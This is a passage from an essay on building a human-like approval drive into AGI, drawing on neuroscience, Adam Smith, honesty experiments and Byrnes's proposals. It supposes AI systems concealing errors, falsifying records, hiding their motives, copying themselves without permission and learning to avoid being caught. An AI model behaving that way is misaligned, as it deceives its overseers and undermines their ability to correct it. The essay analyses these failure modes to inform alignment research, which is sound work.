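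Will and colleagues conclude from this that sociometer theory needs correcting. In their data, self-esteem tracked recent changes in a person's standing more than the total acceptance they had accumulated. Being among approving people was not enough to raise it. On this model, a celebrity with a million reliable admirers would gain very little self-esteem from another compliment.

The equation is attractive for designing an approval drive because its central term, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward it expected, is the one reinforcement learning uses. But the equation measures how people say they feel rather than what they will work for, and the researchers chose the +1 for approval themselves. The equation's fit suggests that the brain treats approval as some kind of reward, but it doesn't explain how approval came to be one.

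### Praise and money in the scanner

*Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (Izuma, Saito and Sadato, 2008) found that a good reputation strongly activated the striatum, in areas that overlapped with those that responded to money, which everyone accepts is rewarding. The experimenters scanned the same 19 people on two days. On the first day, participants picked cards and won 0, 30 or 60 yen each time. They then filled in personality questionnaires and introduced themselves on video, believing that others would judge them. On the second day, they saw their own photograph with words that supposedly summed up the judges' impressions, but every participant got the same words. The experimenters also showed them impressions of other people, to check that pleasant words weren't rewarding by themselves.

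Two kinds of reward can activate the same brain area without sharing any neurons, because each dot in a brain scan averages over a great many cells. Wake and Izuma (2017), in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, point out that physical pain and the pain of rejection had looked alike in scans until finer analysis found different patterns within the shared areas. They applied the same kind of analysis to the 2008 data, training a program to distinguish high winnings from no winnings by the pattern of activity in the left caudate, a part of the striatum. When tested on high praise versus no praise, the program was correct 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program trained on praise and tested on money was correct 55.3% of the time. In the left putamen, a neighbouring part that had also responded to both rewards, the patterns for money and praise showed no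 significant similarity.

There is probably some shared code, but these are small effects in 19 people. The evidence for shared areas is stronger. *Love is analogous to money in human brain* pooled studies of people anticipating a reward, with 696 participants for social rewards and 2,060 for money, and found a common circuit. *Learning under social versus nonsocial uncertainty* pooled studies of prediction errors and found that the striatum responded to both social and nonsocial errors, and that no region was more likely to respond to social ones.

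*Sincere praise and flattery* adds a hint that the brain's response to praise depends on whether the praise is sincere. The right nucleus accumbens, at the bottom of the striatum, responded more to sincere praise than to flattery. However, neither response differed significantly from the response to the control condition, so it's hard to say that sincere praise was rewarding and flattery wasn't.

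All of these studies share a weakness, which is that researchers infer from activity in the striatum that the person found something rewarding. *On the relationship between the social brain, social connectedness, and wellbeing*, a review, notes that this assumes that whatever engages such regions is rewarding. That assumption is doubtful. *The Effects of Social Feedback Through the "Like" Feature on Brain Activity*, a review of research on social media, reports that the striatum responds to both positive and negative social feedback, and few people enjoy negative feedback.

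### Working for likes

Behaviour gives more direct evidence, because rewards are supposed to change what people do. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), Björn Lindström and colleagues analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and hobby forums. They treated posting the way animal researchers treat a rat pressing a lever for food. Posting takes some effort, but users who wait miss out on likes they could be collecting. If likes are rewarding, people should post sooner when likes have been coming in at a higher rate, and they did.

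Popular users might post more often for other reasons, such as having more to say or something to sell. So Lindström and colleagues also built a mock social media site for 176 volunteers and controlled the likes themselves. People posted faster when they were getting more likes. This is strong evidence that approval from strangers can drive behaviour, at least for small stakes. There is also some evidence linking the brain's response to behaviour. *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* found that people used social media more if their nucleus accumbens responded more to gains in their own reputation than to gains in other people's.

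### An innate reward or a learned one

None of this shows that approval is a primary reward, meaning one that is built into the brain's reward function rather than learned. People have to learn to want money, yet winning it activates the striatum, as food does. If praise and money produce similar brain activity, perhaps people learned to want praise in the same way.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* describes how approval could become rewarding. A caregiver's mood predicts what is about to happen to a child. Contented parents bring food, warmth and gentle touch, while angry ones make loud and unpleasant noises. The child learns these correlations through the same general learning that teaches it to avoid flames, and eventually finds a happy parent rewarding in itself. Psychologists call this secondary reinforcement. On this account, people aren't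 born valuing approval, but as adults they value it for its own sake and don't have to calculate what it will bring them.

An evolutionary explanation can't settle whether approval is innately rewarding, because it fits both views. The same essay argues that responding to approval is useful, since being scolded is a much safer way to learn about poisonous mushrooms than eating one. It also helps maintain a good reputation, which may be the most valuable possession of people who own little. Evolution could have met these needs either by making approval innately rewarding or through general learning and attentive parents.

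It would help to know whether approval pleases babies before they have had a chance to connect it with anything else, but that chance comes very early. Some of the learning might even start before birth, since a mother's emotional state affects the hormones and nutrients that reach a fetus. A cleaner test would be to raise a child with a smile and a chime paired with food equally often, though nobody could do this in practice. If approval is only a learned reward, the two should become about equally attractive, other things being equal. If the smile became more attractive, that would suggest a built-in advantage, although a built-in tendency to learn faster about faces could produce the same result.

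Another test is whether approval stays rewarding once it stops leading to anything else good. Unlike a primary reward, a purely learned reward should then fade. In the experiment by Will and colleagues, thumbs-ups raised participants' self-esteem even though they came from strangers who could do nothing for them. This is only slight evidence that approval is a primary reward, because a few hours in a laboratory won't undo what people learned over twenty years in which approval usually came with something good.

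Byrnes's hypothesis falls between the two views. He thinks an innate circuit provides the reward, but the brain has to learn which situations mean that someone thinks well of us.

Whether approval is a primary reward in humans or something they learn to value matters a great deal to someone writing a reward function. If it is primary, copying the human drive means writing code for it. If it is learned, the programmer could leave it out, reward the AGI for something simpler, and have humans give that reward along with praise. Suppose praise always comes just before a battery charge with a reward of 1, so the AGI's learned value for praise settles at 1. Later the AGI gets its own power supply, and praise is followed by nothing. If each unrewarded compliment lowers the learned value by 10%, it will be about 0.12 after twenty of them. The AGI would stop caring what people thought at about the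 time it stopped needing them for power, which is when people would most want it to care.

If approval were written into the reward function, each instance of it would keep producing reward, so the AGI would continue to value it. Human adults still enjoy praise long after they can feed themselves, but they never become as independent of other people as an AGI might. A programmer could also try to preserve a learned value by stopping the learning at the right time. But the programmer might choose the wrong time, and stopping would prevent much of the further learning that makes such a machine useful.

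### The missing cells

The most direct evidence for an innate drive would be the cells that produce it. Byrnes's theory requires cells for the friend-or-enemy dial and another group that is active when a person thinks of another human being. Nobody has found any of these cells in humans or established that other animals have them. Ordinary brain scans are unlikely to find them, because cells with quite different functions can be within a millimetre or two of each other.

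In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recorded from individual cells in mice and switched them on with light to look for a need for company that works like hunger. They separated female mice from their sisters for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its companion when reunited, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days.

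In mice, the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, contains two groups of cells that respond to isolation and reunion. One group was active while a mouse was alone and became inactive when another mouse arrived. Activating these cells made mice seek contact even when they had not been isolated, and mice avoided the place where this happened, so the feeling was evidently unpleasant. The other group became active on reunion. Activating it made isolated mice seek less contact, and mice preferred the place where this happened. These cells also connect to the first group, apparently inhibiting it, and to the brain's dopamine system.

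This lends some support to Byrnes's account, because it shows that a mammal's hypothalamus can contain specialised cells for a social need. The medial preoptic area is also where Byrnes, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), had guessed the cells for thinking about others might be. In *Social drives 2*, he suggests that the friend and enemy cells inhibit each other, by analogy with the cells for hunger and fullness. Liu and colleagues also draw an analogy with hunger when describing the cells they found.

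But the need Liu and colleagues discovered is for touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider wanted company as much after three days as mice that had been alone. Running through a tunnel lined with soft cloth partly satisfied the need and silenced more than 90% of the isolation cells, though a tunnel can't approve of a mouse. The study did not test approval, and it isn't obvious how anyone would test it in a mouse.

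Other recent work supports an innate need for other people but has the same limit, since a person can have company without anyone's admiration. In *Acute partner loss enhances social motivation and nucleus accumbens dopamine release*, Komatsu, Black and colleagues (2026) separated prairie voles, which form lasting bonds, from their partners. The voles became more motivated to seek company and released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. According to *Beyond clinical risk*, craving company in humans activates midbrain regions also involved in craving food.

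This evidence may even support the rival explanation, that people learn to value approval because it accompanies innate rewards. If babies are born with a need for touch and company, and approving adults meet that need, then approval accompanies another innate reward.

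## Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

People who enjoy approval can end up wanting different things, whether they were born enjoying it or learned to. One person may want others to think she is honest, while another may want to be honest and be pleased when others notice. The two behave alike most of the time, but the first loses nothing by telling a lie that nobody will discover. An AGI that found approval rewarding could turn out like either.

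### Adam Smith's two desires

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith distinguished the love of praise, which is the desire for other people's good opinion, from the love of praiseworthiness, which is the desire to deserve that opinion even if nobody ever holds it. Smith thought the two blend so thoroughly that people often can't tell which one they acted on.

Smith's main evidence is how people feel about praise they don't deserve. He argues that someone who applauds us for a thing we didn't do is really applauding somebody else, and that the applause ought to embarrass us by reminding us of what we are not. He compares it to compliments on a complexion that is mostly make-up. Some people enjoy such praise anyway, like the liar who entertains others with adventures he never had. Smith explains that the liar sees himself as the people he has fooled see him, and never considers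 how they would see him if they knew the truth.

People can also deserve praise and never get it. Smith says that someone who has behaved well in secret takes comfort from thinking how others would regard him if they knew. He points out that people have given their lives for fame after death, though they could only imagine the applause. He reasons that if praise that comes too late to enjoy can move people, then praise that they deserve but will never receive should move them too. He claims that guilt works the same way, and that criminals whom nobody suspected have sometimes confessed because they couldn't bear knowing what they deserved.

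Undeserved blame is harder for Smith to explain. If people cared only about what they deserved, a false accusation would trouble them as little as false praise pleases them, but Smith admits that it can torment even the steadiest people. His example is Jean Calas, an innocent man whom a court in Toulouse condemned to die on the wheel for murdering his son. When a monk urged him to confess, Calas asked whether the monk could believe he was guilty. Smith offers several reasons why false blame hurts so much. Pain is sharper than pleasure. A person can get rid of false praise by disowning it, but people doubt an accused man's denials. And hardly anyone knows for certain what he is capable of, so his neighbours' suspicion adds to the doubt he already has about himself.

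Smith builds on this last reason, in which other people's opinions serve as evidence. He says that the less sure we are of our own judgements, the more we care about those of others. Poets crave praise, and form factions to get it, because they can't prove that a poem is good. Mathematicians can check a proof for themselves, and the two best he knew never seemed to mind when the public ignored their work.

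But praise can't matter only as evidence that we deserve it. Smith observes that a man who went to court only to find out whether he was in the right would never bribe the judges, because he would learn nothing from a verdict he had paid for. People do bribe judges, because they also want to win. Newton wanted to win too, although Smith cites him as another mathematician untroubled by neglect. Even though he could be certain of his mathematics, he fought Leibniz for years over who had invented calculus, and secretly drafted much of the Royal Society report that decided the dispute in his favour.

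### Where the second desire comes from

Smith thinks our desire for praise comes largely from our desire to deserve it. We begin by admiring other people for their qualities, and then want to have those qualities ourselves. To find out whether we do, we have to look at our own conduct as an outsider would. Smith calls this imagined outsider the impartial spectator, who knows what we did and why but has no stake in the matter. We welcome other people's praise mostly because it confirms the judgment we have already made from the spectator's point of view.

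He also argues that a desire for approval alone would only have made people want to seem fit for society, and so led them to "the affectation of virtue, and to the concealment of vice". Since many people want to actually be fit for society, he concludes that nature must also have given them a desire to deserve approval.

Smith describes the spectator as a higher court to which people can appeal when the public misjudges them, but he admits that public opinion can sway it. When everyone around us loudly condemns us, the spectator judges in our favour only hesitantly, and most of us hardly dare to acquit ourselves.

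Byrnes, by contrast, writes in a comment on *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* that pride in a virtue develops from a lifetime of other people's approval, but is quite different from planning to get more of it. He thinks people sometimes act on this pride even when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it. Smith's examples show that the two desires aim at different things, but a single source of reward could still produce both, just as people can learn to value things other than the rewards they learned from. If Byrnes is right, a programmer who wrote an approval drive would still not know which of the two desires the AGI would acquire.

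Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch-born doctor and satirist, had denied half a century earlier that people have a separate desire to deserve praise. In *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), he claimed that rulers made people governable by flattering them. Rulers praised self-denial as noble and compared the self-indulgent to animals, and people gave up real advantages to be counted among the noble. On this view, society produces virtue by praising people for it, and even someone who does good in secret gets a reward, because he enjoys contemplating his own worth.

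Smith replied in a later part of his book, *Of Systems of Moral Philosophy*, where he put Mandeville's theory among the "licentious systems" and denied that wanting to deserve honour is vanity. The two men largely agree about what happens when someone does good in secret, but disagree about what to call the pleasure he gets from it. A better way to tell wanting praise from wanting to deserve it is to offer someone praise he hasn't earned and see whether he corrects the mistake.

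David Hume's position, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and his essays, lies between theirs. He thought praise pleases us because we come to share the admirer's feelings. It pleases us most when it comes from people whose judgement we respect and concerns qualities we already value in ourselves. He knew that plagiarists enjoy praise they haven't earned, but considered this a kind of daydream. In general, he thought loving fame for good deeds was so close to loving the deeds themselves that the two were hard to separate. That is a reasonable view of people whose neighbours are about as clever as they are, because their surest way to become known for generosity is to be generous. An AGI that could fool everyone would have easier ways to gain that reputation.

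### Four things an AGI might want

A programmer has to define these desires more exactly than Smith did. "Wanting approval" could mean wanting approval now or wanting it later. "Wanting to deserve it" could mean wanting to do what the approver would approve of if fully informed, or wanting to do what merits approval regardless of what anyone thinks.

Suppose a town asks an AGI whether its flood wall is high enough. The AGI writes a report saying that it is. Dana, the town engineer, admires the report, and the council cancels its plans to raise the wall. A week later, the AGI notices that it used the wrong figure for the river's peak height. The wall is too low, and nobody else is likely to find the error soon.

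If the AGI wants Dana's approval now, it will say nothing, because a correction would turn her admiration into annoyance. It also has no reason to check its other reports.

If the AGI wants her approval later, it has to consider how likely she is to discover a cover-up. Suppose her lasting admiration is worth 10 to the AGI, her discovering a cover-up is worth −20, and admitting the error is worth 4, because she would be disappointed by the error but would respect the honesty. If she finds out with probability p, staying silent is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p, or 10 − 30p, which is more than 4 when p is below 0.2. So the AGI will admit the error only if it thinks the risk of exposure is above one in five, and even then it might prefer to reduce the risk by altering the river records.

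If the AGI wants to do what Dana would approve of with full information, it will probably correct the report, since she would want to know that the wall was too low. Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents uses this kind of informed approval. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* imagines a human overseer, Hugh, rating each of the AGI's decisions with the hypothetical help of powerful computers, hindsight, many assistants and a very long time to think. The post *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* describes a closely related target, the near-term outcome a person would choose after thinking at length. It compares this to AlphaZero, whose first choice of move may differ from the one it would pick after an enormous search.

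Full information wouldn't make Dana fair, though. Suppose the report won her a promotion, and she would rather risk a flood than lose it. Then she would approve of silence even if she knew everything.

An AGI that wanted to do what merits approval would still correct the report, because people live behind the wall. But someone has to define what merits approval. If that definition is wrong, Dana's objections won't fix it, because the AGI is willing to overrule her. The same independence that leads it to admit the error could also lead it to ignore people who are right.

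Smith's praiseworthiness covers these last two aims. He writes of how others would regard us if they knew more, and of deserving praise that nobody gives. His spectator combines the two by being both impartial and well informed. A programmer could borrow this idea by making the AGI's target what Dana would approve of if she knew everything and had nothing to gain or lose. This would be a better target than the real Dana's opinion, but it depends on the AGI's model of a Dana who doesn't exist, which creates other problems.

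An approval drive by itself doesn't aim at deserving approval. As long as Dana doesn't know the truth, she thinks well of the AGI, and that is enough to keep the reward coming.

### Why people hide the wish for esteem

Dana might think less of the AGI if she knew how much it wanted her to admire it. The social theorist Jon Elster called it a general axiom that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (Brennan and Pettit, 2000) explains why this often holds. If I think you are being kind to win my approval, I can no longer infer from your kindness how you would behave with no one watching. I may also think less of you for pretending.

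They argue that the axiom has limits. It applies much more to virtues than to skills, since a pianist who is obviously showing off may still play brilliantly. Even with virtues, people don't mind a moderate wish for esteem, and would think someone without any such wish shameless. People may also forgive the wish when the results are good. Perhaps Oskar Schindler saved his Jewish workers partly because he couldn't bear their low opinion, but people would still think far better of him than of a less vain man who did nothing.

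People who want esteem can also avoid the penalty by hiding the fact. Brennan and Pettit describe three ways to do it:

- **Covert pursuit.** People conceal what they are after, for example by arranging things so that they seem not to have expected anyone to notice their good deed.
- **Indirect pursuit.** They praise a group they belong to, which looks selfless and raises their own standing along with the group's.
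- **Virtual pursuit.** They follow habits that happen to win esteem and rarely think about it, but would change those habits if the esteem stopped.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to build an approval drive into an AGI. Its approvers would most want to know whether it was honest and loyal, but people doubt these qualities when someone seems eager to display them. If people approved of the AGI less whenever it seemed anxious to impress them, it would get more reward by seeming not to care. The approval drive would then reward it for hiding its motives, even if nobody had programmed it to do so. The programmers who wrote the drive would know it was there, but the AGI could still hide which of its good deeds were for show.

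Virtual pursuit is the most hopeful case, since the agent's everyday motives can be decent. A researcher may love her work and rarely think about her reputation, yet move to another field if colleagues stopped respecting what she did. An AGI like this would behave well until good behaviour stopped earning esteem. Its programmers would therefore learn little from watching it while everyone admired it, and would need to see what it did when honest work brought indifference or contempt.

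Esteem also depends on comparison. Brennan and Pettit note that an owner who doesn't clean up after his dog attracts far more contempt where most owners do than where hardly anyone does. Similarly, honesty wins more admiration when it is rare. An AGI that wanted esteem for its honesty would therefore gain if its rivals lied, or if people thought they did, while an AGI that simply wanted to be honest would not.

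Brennan and Pettit add that nobody can decide to esteem someone, because esteem is an involuntary response to how that person seems. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that the AGI could earn approval in ordinary conversation, by solving a problem for someone who then says "great!" If the person says it only because the training procedure requires it, the AGI gets no esteem. An AGI clever enough to see this would get little reward from the word, so its trainers' praise would have to be sincere.

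Brennan himself came to doubt that the wish for esteem could explain everything about norms. UNC Philosophy Department's *In Honor of Geoffrey Brennan* (2022), an abstract for a lecture by Pettit, recalls his worry that norms that originate in self-interest could give people only prudential reasons to follow them, which is the same objection Smith raised.

### Being honest and being seen as honest

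Economists have used dice to test something close to Smith's distinction. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid more for reporting a higher one. Nobody can tell whether any one person lied, but if far more than a sixth of the participants report a six, some of them did. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this general kind, with 270,616 decisions by 44,390 people in 47 countries.

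The studies are compared on a scale where −1 is the lowest-paying report, 0 is the average payment for honest reporting and +1 is the highest-paying report. The average would be +1 if everyone cared only about money, but it was 0.234. With a die that pays a dollar for each spot, honest people would make $3.50 on average, and people who always reported a six would make $6. An average of 0.234 corresponds to about $4.09 (3.50 + 0.234 × 2.50), so people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Larger payments made almost no difference, although the most anyone could gain was about $50. Repeating the task slightly reduced lying.

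People also lied by less than they could have. In nearly all the studies with six possible outcomes, participants reported the second-best outcome more often than would happen by chance. One explanation is that reporting a five still pays well and looks less suspicious than reporting a six.

Abeler and colleagues then turned the possible motives into mathematical models. In some, people dislike lying even if nobody finds out, whether because of conscience, religion or self-image. In others, people feel better about lying if they think others lie too. In the rest, people care about their reputation. Existing data ruled out a model in which people cared about money and about seeming honest, but not about being honest, because it often predicted that everyone would give the same report, which never happened. Eleven other models fitted the data, so Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with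 1,610 students to distinguish between them.

In one experiment, students drew a chip from an envelope and reported whether it said £4 or £10, which was what they would be paid. In the first group 10% of the chips said £10, and in the second 60% did. The researchers chose the group sizes so that about 131 students in each should have drawn a £4 chip, but 80 reported one in the first group and only 43 in the second. If nobody lied to get less money, 39% of those who drew £4 lied in the first group and 67% in the second. A purely private dislike of lying can't explain this difference, since the lie was the same in both groups. But the lie was less believable in the first group, where, on the same assumption, about 77% of the students who reported £10 were lying, compared with about 31% in the second.

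Another experiment led students to expect more or less lying from others. The average guess at the share of earlier participants who had reported £10 rose from 41% to 62%, but the students' own reports hardly changed. This counts against the models based on comparison, though the experiment was too small to detect an effect of less than about 15 percentage points. In a third experiment, students exaggerated less when the experimenters could see the true draw, even though the payment procedure kept the students anonymous. None of them lied to get less money in order to look honest.

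Only two models survived all the tests, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest. In one of them, a person who draws ω and reports r has the utility:

u(r) − θ_LC × c(r, ω) − θ_RH × υ(Λ(r))

Here u(r) is the value of the money, and c(r, ω) is the utility a person privately loses by lying, which is lowest for a true report. Λ(r) is the share of people making that report who are lying, and υ converts this share into the utility lost from being suspected. The two θs measure how much this person cares about being honest and seeming honest.

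A student might draw £4, value each pound at 1, lose 2 to a bad conscience if she tells any lie, and lose a further 6 multiplied by the share of liars. Telling the truth is worth 4 to her, since nobody suspects a £4 report. In the first group, lying is worth 10 − 2 − 6 × 0.77, or about 3.4, so she tells the truth. In the second, it is worth 10 − 2 − 6 × 0.31, or about 6.1, so she lies. The loss from her conscience is the same in both groups, but lying becomes worthwhile in the second because more people there could be telling the truth when they report £10.

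This is good evidence that most people's honesty is a mixture, as Smith thought. It is weaker evidence about where the private aversion to lying comes from, because the model would look the same whether that aversion grew out of years of approval or had nothing to do with approval. The experiments also involved small sums. But the same mixture could fail in a machine that copied it, because a very capable AGI could make almost any lie believable. Lying would then pose almost no risk to its reputation, and its good behaviour would depend entirely on its private aversion to lying.

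### Two routes to pride

Byrnes tries to explain how that private part might develop. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines a man called Bob who becomes a proud wine connoisseur, and describes two ways this could have happened.

The "person-first" route starts with Bob's friends and favourite celebrities, who love wine. When he talks about wine, his friends are pleased, and their pleasure rewards him. Later he gets a smaller reward from imagining how they would feel if they saw him choosing a bottle. Knowing about wine becomes part of how he sees himself.

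On the "desire-first" route, Bob just loves drinking wine. Byrnes suggests two ways this could become pride, and thinks both may operate. Bob might hear someone, perhaps a film character, talk passionately about wine, and find it so exciting that he starts to admire the speaker. He is then proud to be a connoisseur because someone he admires would think well of one. Alternatively, his own delight in wine might affect his sense of how other people feel when he shares it with them. Byrnes used to attribute this second effect to a mistaken belief that others share our tastes. He now suspects some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, though he is still quite uncertain. The difference matters because a smart AGI would soon correct a mistaken belief, but cross-talk might last.

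The first version of the desire-first route is close to Smith's account of emulation, in which people start by admiring a quality and only later care what its possessors think of them. Smith thought this admiration was natural to everyone, whereas in Byrnes's theory it must come from a liking the person already has.

### Whether seeming honest is easier to learn

For an AGI, Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. On the person-first route, programmers could choose whose approval the AGI cares about, say Hugh's, but would have little control over which of his standards it learned. Even if Hugh values honesty above everything, the common feature of the AGI's successes will be that he expressed approval, sometimes because the AGI had fooled him.

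Suppose Hugh reads 100 of the AGI's reports. Ninety are honest and look honest, five are honest but look evasive, and five are dishonest but look honest. He approves of the 95 that look honest. The rule "Hugh approves of reports that look honest" is right all 100 times, while "Hugh approves of honest reports" is right only 90 times. A system that learns by predicting what will happen next will favour the first rule, because Hugh reacts to what he sees.

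Byrnes considers whether programmers could avoid this problem by stopping the relevant part of the AGI's learning after it learns to be honest but before it learns to fake honesty, which would preserve the good motive. He doubts that the learning would happen in that order, because how a remark comes across affects the listener's reaction immediately.

His argument is strong, but it seems to fit people less well. Children also get approval for seeming honest, and yet the dice experiments suggest that most adults dislike lying in itself. Part of the reason may be that people are bad at lying. Keeping a false story consistent takes effort, so telling the truth is often the easiest way for a child to seem truthful, and over time the child may come to take pride in the habit. A powerful AGI would lie more easily and might never go through such a stage. The argument is therefore more convincing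 about AGIs than about people, and the human example offers less reassurance.

### From disliking confusion to telling the truth

Byrnes hopes to get honesty by the desire-first route instead. He would start by giving his truth-seeking AGI a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. These alone would not make it honest with others, and any agent with goals has reasons to avoid confusion anyway. But an AGI that loved understanding might admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, want to be like them, and come to take pride in sharing what it had worked out. He thinks compassion can spread in a similar way. People like having compassionate friends, so they come to admire compassion and take pride in their own.

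His main evidence is his own reactions. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed, even if that person wouldn't much mind the lie. He is also hardly bothered by annoying people with a public disagreement if he is confident that he is right. He concludes that although his shame resembles ordinary fear of disapproval, he cares mainly about being honest and correct.

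In the comments on *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, one person wondered whether the smartest people, such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao, go into mathematics because others can easily check the results. This resembles Smith's theory about mathematicians and poets. Byrnes agreed that this might be part of the reason, but thought such people must also love the subject. One of his children, at about eight, would interrupt a dinner conversation about politics to share a discovery about perfect squares. The boy plainly enjoyed the squares before anyone admired him for it, and he also wanted to tell people.

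These examples make the first half of the route plausible, since some people love understanding things and are eager to share what they learn. The step from there to general honesty is weaker. Someone can be scrupulous about physics and still cheat on his expenses. In the flood-wall case, an AGI that hated being wrong would probably correct the river figure, because the error would bother it. But if it had copied itself onto another computer without permission, it could keep that secret without misunderstanding anything. A love of understanding does least to encourage honesty about the AGI's own conduct, which is the kind its programmers would need most.

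Byrnes admits that the plan looks odd. He says that if he knew about algorithms but nothing about people, he would never propose making a machine honest by combining a social drive with a hatred of confusion and hoping they interact correctly. When he is pessimistic, he doubts that anything so convoluted would survive new technologies, new ideas and a huge imbalance of power. When he is optimistic, he thinks that because people would never have thought of this plan without the human example, there may be simpler methods that nobody has found yet. He raises the possibility of a third route, open only to machines, in which programmers would examine the AGI's internal concepts and somehow intervene directly, but he hasn't worked out how.

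## Reward computed from the agent's own model of its approver

Bob, the wine connoisseur, can feel proud as he picks a bottle in an empty shop. Nobody is there to be impressed, so if approval is what rewards him, his brain must be responding to the thought of other people's approval. Similarly, an AGI's reward function could look inside the AGI and respond whenever it thinks of its approver, Hugh, smiling, instead of waiting until Hugh smiles. Byrnes puts most of his hope in this approach and has proposed how the human brain might do it.

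### Rewarding actions and rewarding thoughts

Both of the main traditions that Byrnes criticises in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) use behaviourist reward, which depends only on outward behaviour and its effects. Points for winning a video game are behaviourist, and so is the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, in which a separate model scores the chatbot's answer. Curiosity reward is one of the few exceptions in the technical literature, because it depends on what the agent expected to see as well as on what it saw.

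A reward for making Hugh smile would be behaviourist, even if the reward were hidden. The robot with the secret reward button learns to want people to notice it following rules because the programmer presses the button only when she notices. She doesn't press it if the robot follows a rule while she is out of the room, but she does if the robot breaks a rule while seeming to follow it. The robot doesn't need to know that the button exists, because training strengthens whatever tends to come before a reward.

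Punishing the robot whenever it gets caught wouldn't solve the problem. Byrnes expects an AI to form separate concepts of breaking a rule successfully and getting caught, and to dislike only getting caught. He imagines a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes. If a riot left the front door open and a bus waiting outside, the prisoner would escape, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't stop him from wanting to get out.

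A commenter objected that the AI's monitors don't have to be perfect, only good enough that it can't systematically exploit them. Such monitoring may be enough to keep an AI under control, but Byrnes is arguing about what the AI would want to do if it were sure it wouldn't be caught.

A reward function that could read the agent's thoughts might penalise a lie while the agent was still considering it, so the penalty wouldn't depend on anyone catching the lie. Another commenter pointed out that the agent could then learn to fake the internal sign of sincerity used to compute the reward. Byrnes partly agreed, since his pessimistic argument also applies to some non-behaviourist rewards, such as curiosity. The reward therefore has to depend on something inside the agent that it can't easily produce without being sincere.

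### How innate circuits could read thoughts about people

A brain's built-in reward circuits have to recognise approval before they can reward it. This is hard because the brain stores what it learns as a huge collection of unlabelled patterns, and no gene can specify in advance which pattern will mean, for example, that Xiu thinks you're cute. Byrnes's solution, set out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, starts with crude detectors in the brainstem, which genes can specify. These respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, much as other detectors respond to a scuttling spider. When one fires, it switches on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about a person".

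The detectors only work when somebody is there. In Byrnes's theory, though, cells in the amygdala and striatum act as predictors, learning which thoughts in the cortex tend to come with the person signal. Eventually, just thinking of Zoe makes a predictor fire, which can switch on the signal even when she is absent. Similarly, someone can shudder on hearing that there is a spider behind him.

The predictors must learn at the right moments. If a spider appears while you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift, your brain shouldn't learn to fear Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem pulls your attention to the spider, and that the relevant predictors learn only while you are attending to what you see.

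Byrnes proposes that the brain reads another person's feelings by briefly ignoring its own body. Normally, the cortex's model of bodily feelings has to match the signals arriving from your body. When the person signal comes on, the brain ignores those bodily signals for a fraction of a second, so the model can settle on whatever feeling best fits the rest of the thought. If you are thinking about Zoe and she looks stressed, the model settles on stress. A predictor that learned to recognise stress from your own body then detects stress, and because the person signal is on, the innate circuits treat the stress as Zoe's. The predictor doesn't learn during these moments, so Zoe's feelings don't distort what it has learned about yours.

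Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, but cautions that it may be just a learned association between Zoe and stress. It also differs from your own reaction to her. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, one predictor signals that talking to her will make you tense, while another signals whether she is tense.

The circuit then turns her feelings into a reward. In simplified form:

reward = importance × friendliness × her pleasure

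Friendliness is the friend-or-enemy dial, which is negative for enemies, and displeasure counts as negative pleasure. If Zoe has an importance of 3 and a friendliness of 1, a pleasure of 0.5 gives a reward of 1.5, and a displeasure of the same size gives −1.5. Byrnes used to think that we crave someone's approval in proportion to how much we like or admire them. He now thinks the craving depends on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them, which would explain why a boss's praise can matter so much to someone who only mildly likes the boss.

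The formula doesn't require Zoe to be thinking about you. Byrnes attributes the desire for approval to when the circuit is active. The detectors fire strongly when someone looks you in the eye, turns to face you or says "hey", and someone doing these things is almost always thinking about you. So the pleasure the circuit rewards is often that person's pleasure with you, and you come to want more of it.

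The theory implies that innate circuits can react to what other people seem to feel but not to what they see or believe, because the brainstem has no model of the world those beliefs describe. This limit is important for AGI. When Hugh is pleased, the circuit registers his pleasure but not the reason for it, so it can't distinguish approval won by honesty from approval won by a successful lie. Any difference in how the two feel must come from the learned part of the brain.

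Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors and fairly confident about the simulations, but he calls his specific circuits "oversimplified at best". His May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still has "a sketch" in its title. To find the cells, he suggests starting with the brain's face detector, tracing where its signals go, and studying each group of cells they reach.

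### From imagined approval to pride

The predictors also learn from the circuit's own activity. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, and Hugh has beamed at him a few times for being honest. Alex's brain learns to expect that reward, and the expectation alone can trigger some of it. Now Alex feels good just picturing Hugh beaming. Byrnes thinks this is what happens when people feel proud. When Alex thinks of himself as honest, the thought pleases him immediately because he is picturing someone Hugh would admire.

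Alex also gets this reward while he is still deciding what to do, so it can affect his plans, whereas the corridor agent in the first section received rewards only for steps it took. If Alex considers tricking Hugh, he immediately imagines Hugh being appalled, so the idea feels bad and he tends to drop it. The real Hugh doesn't have to find out, or even exist. *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* gives Jesus and cartoon characters as examples of approvers who can shape someone's pride. Nobody can gain anything by deceiving a cartoon character, so this sort of pride gives people no reason to scheme.

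### Judging plans with the present Hugh

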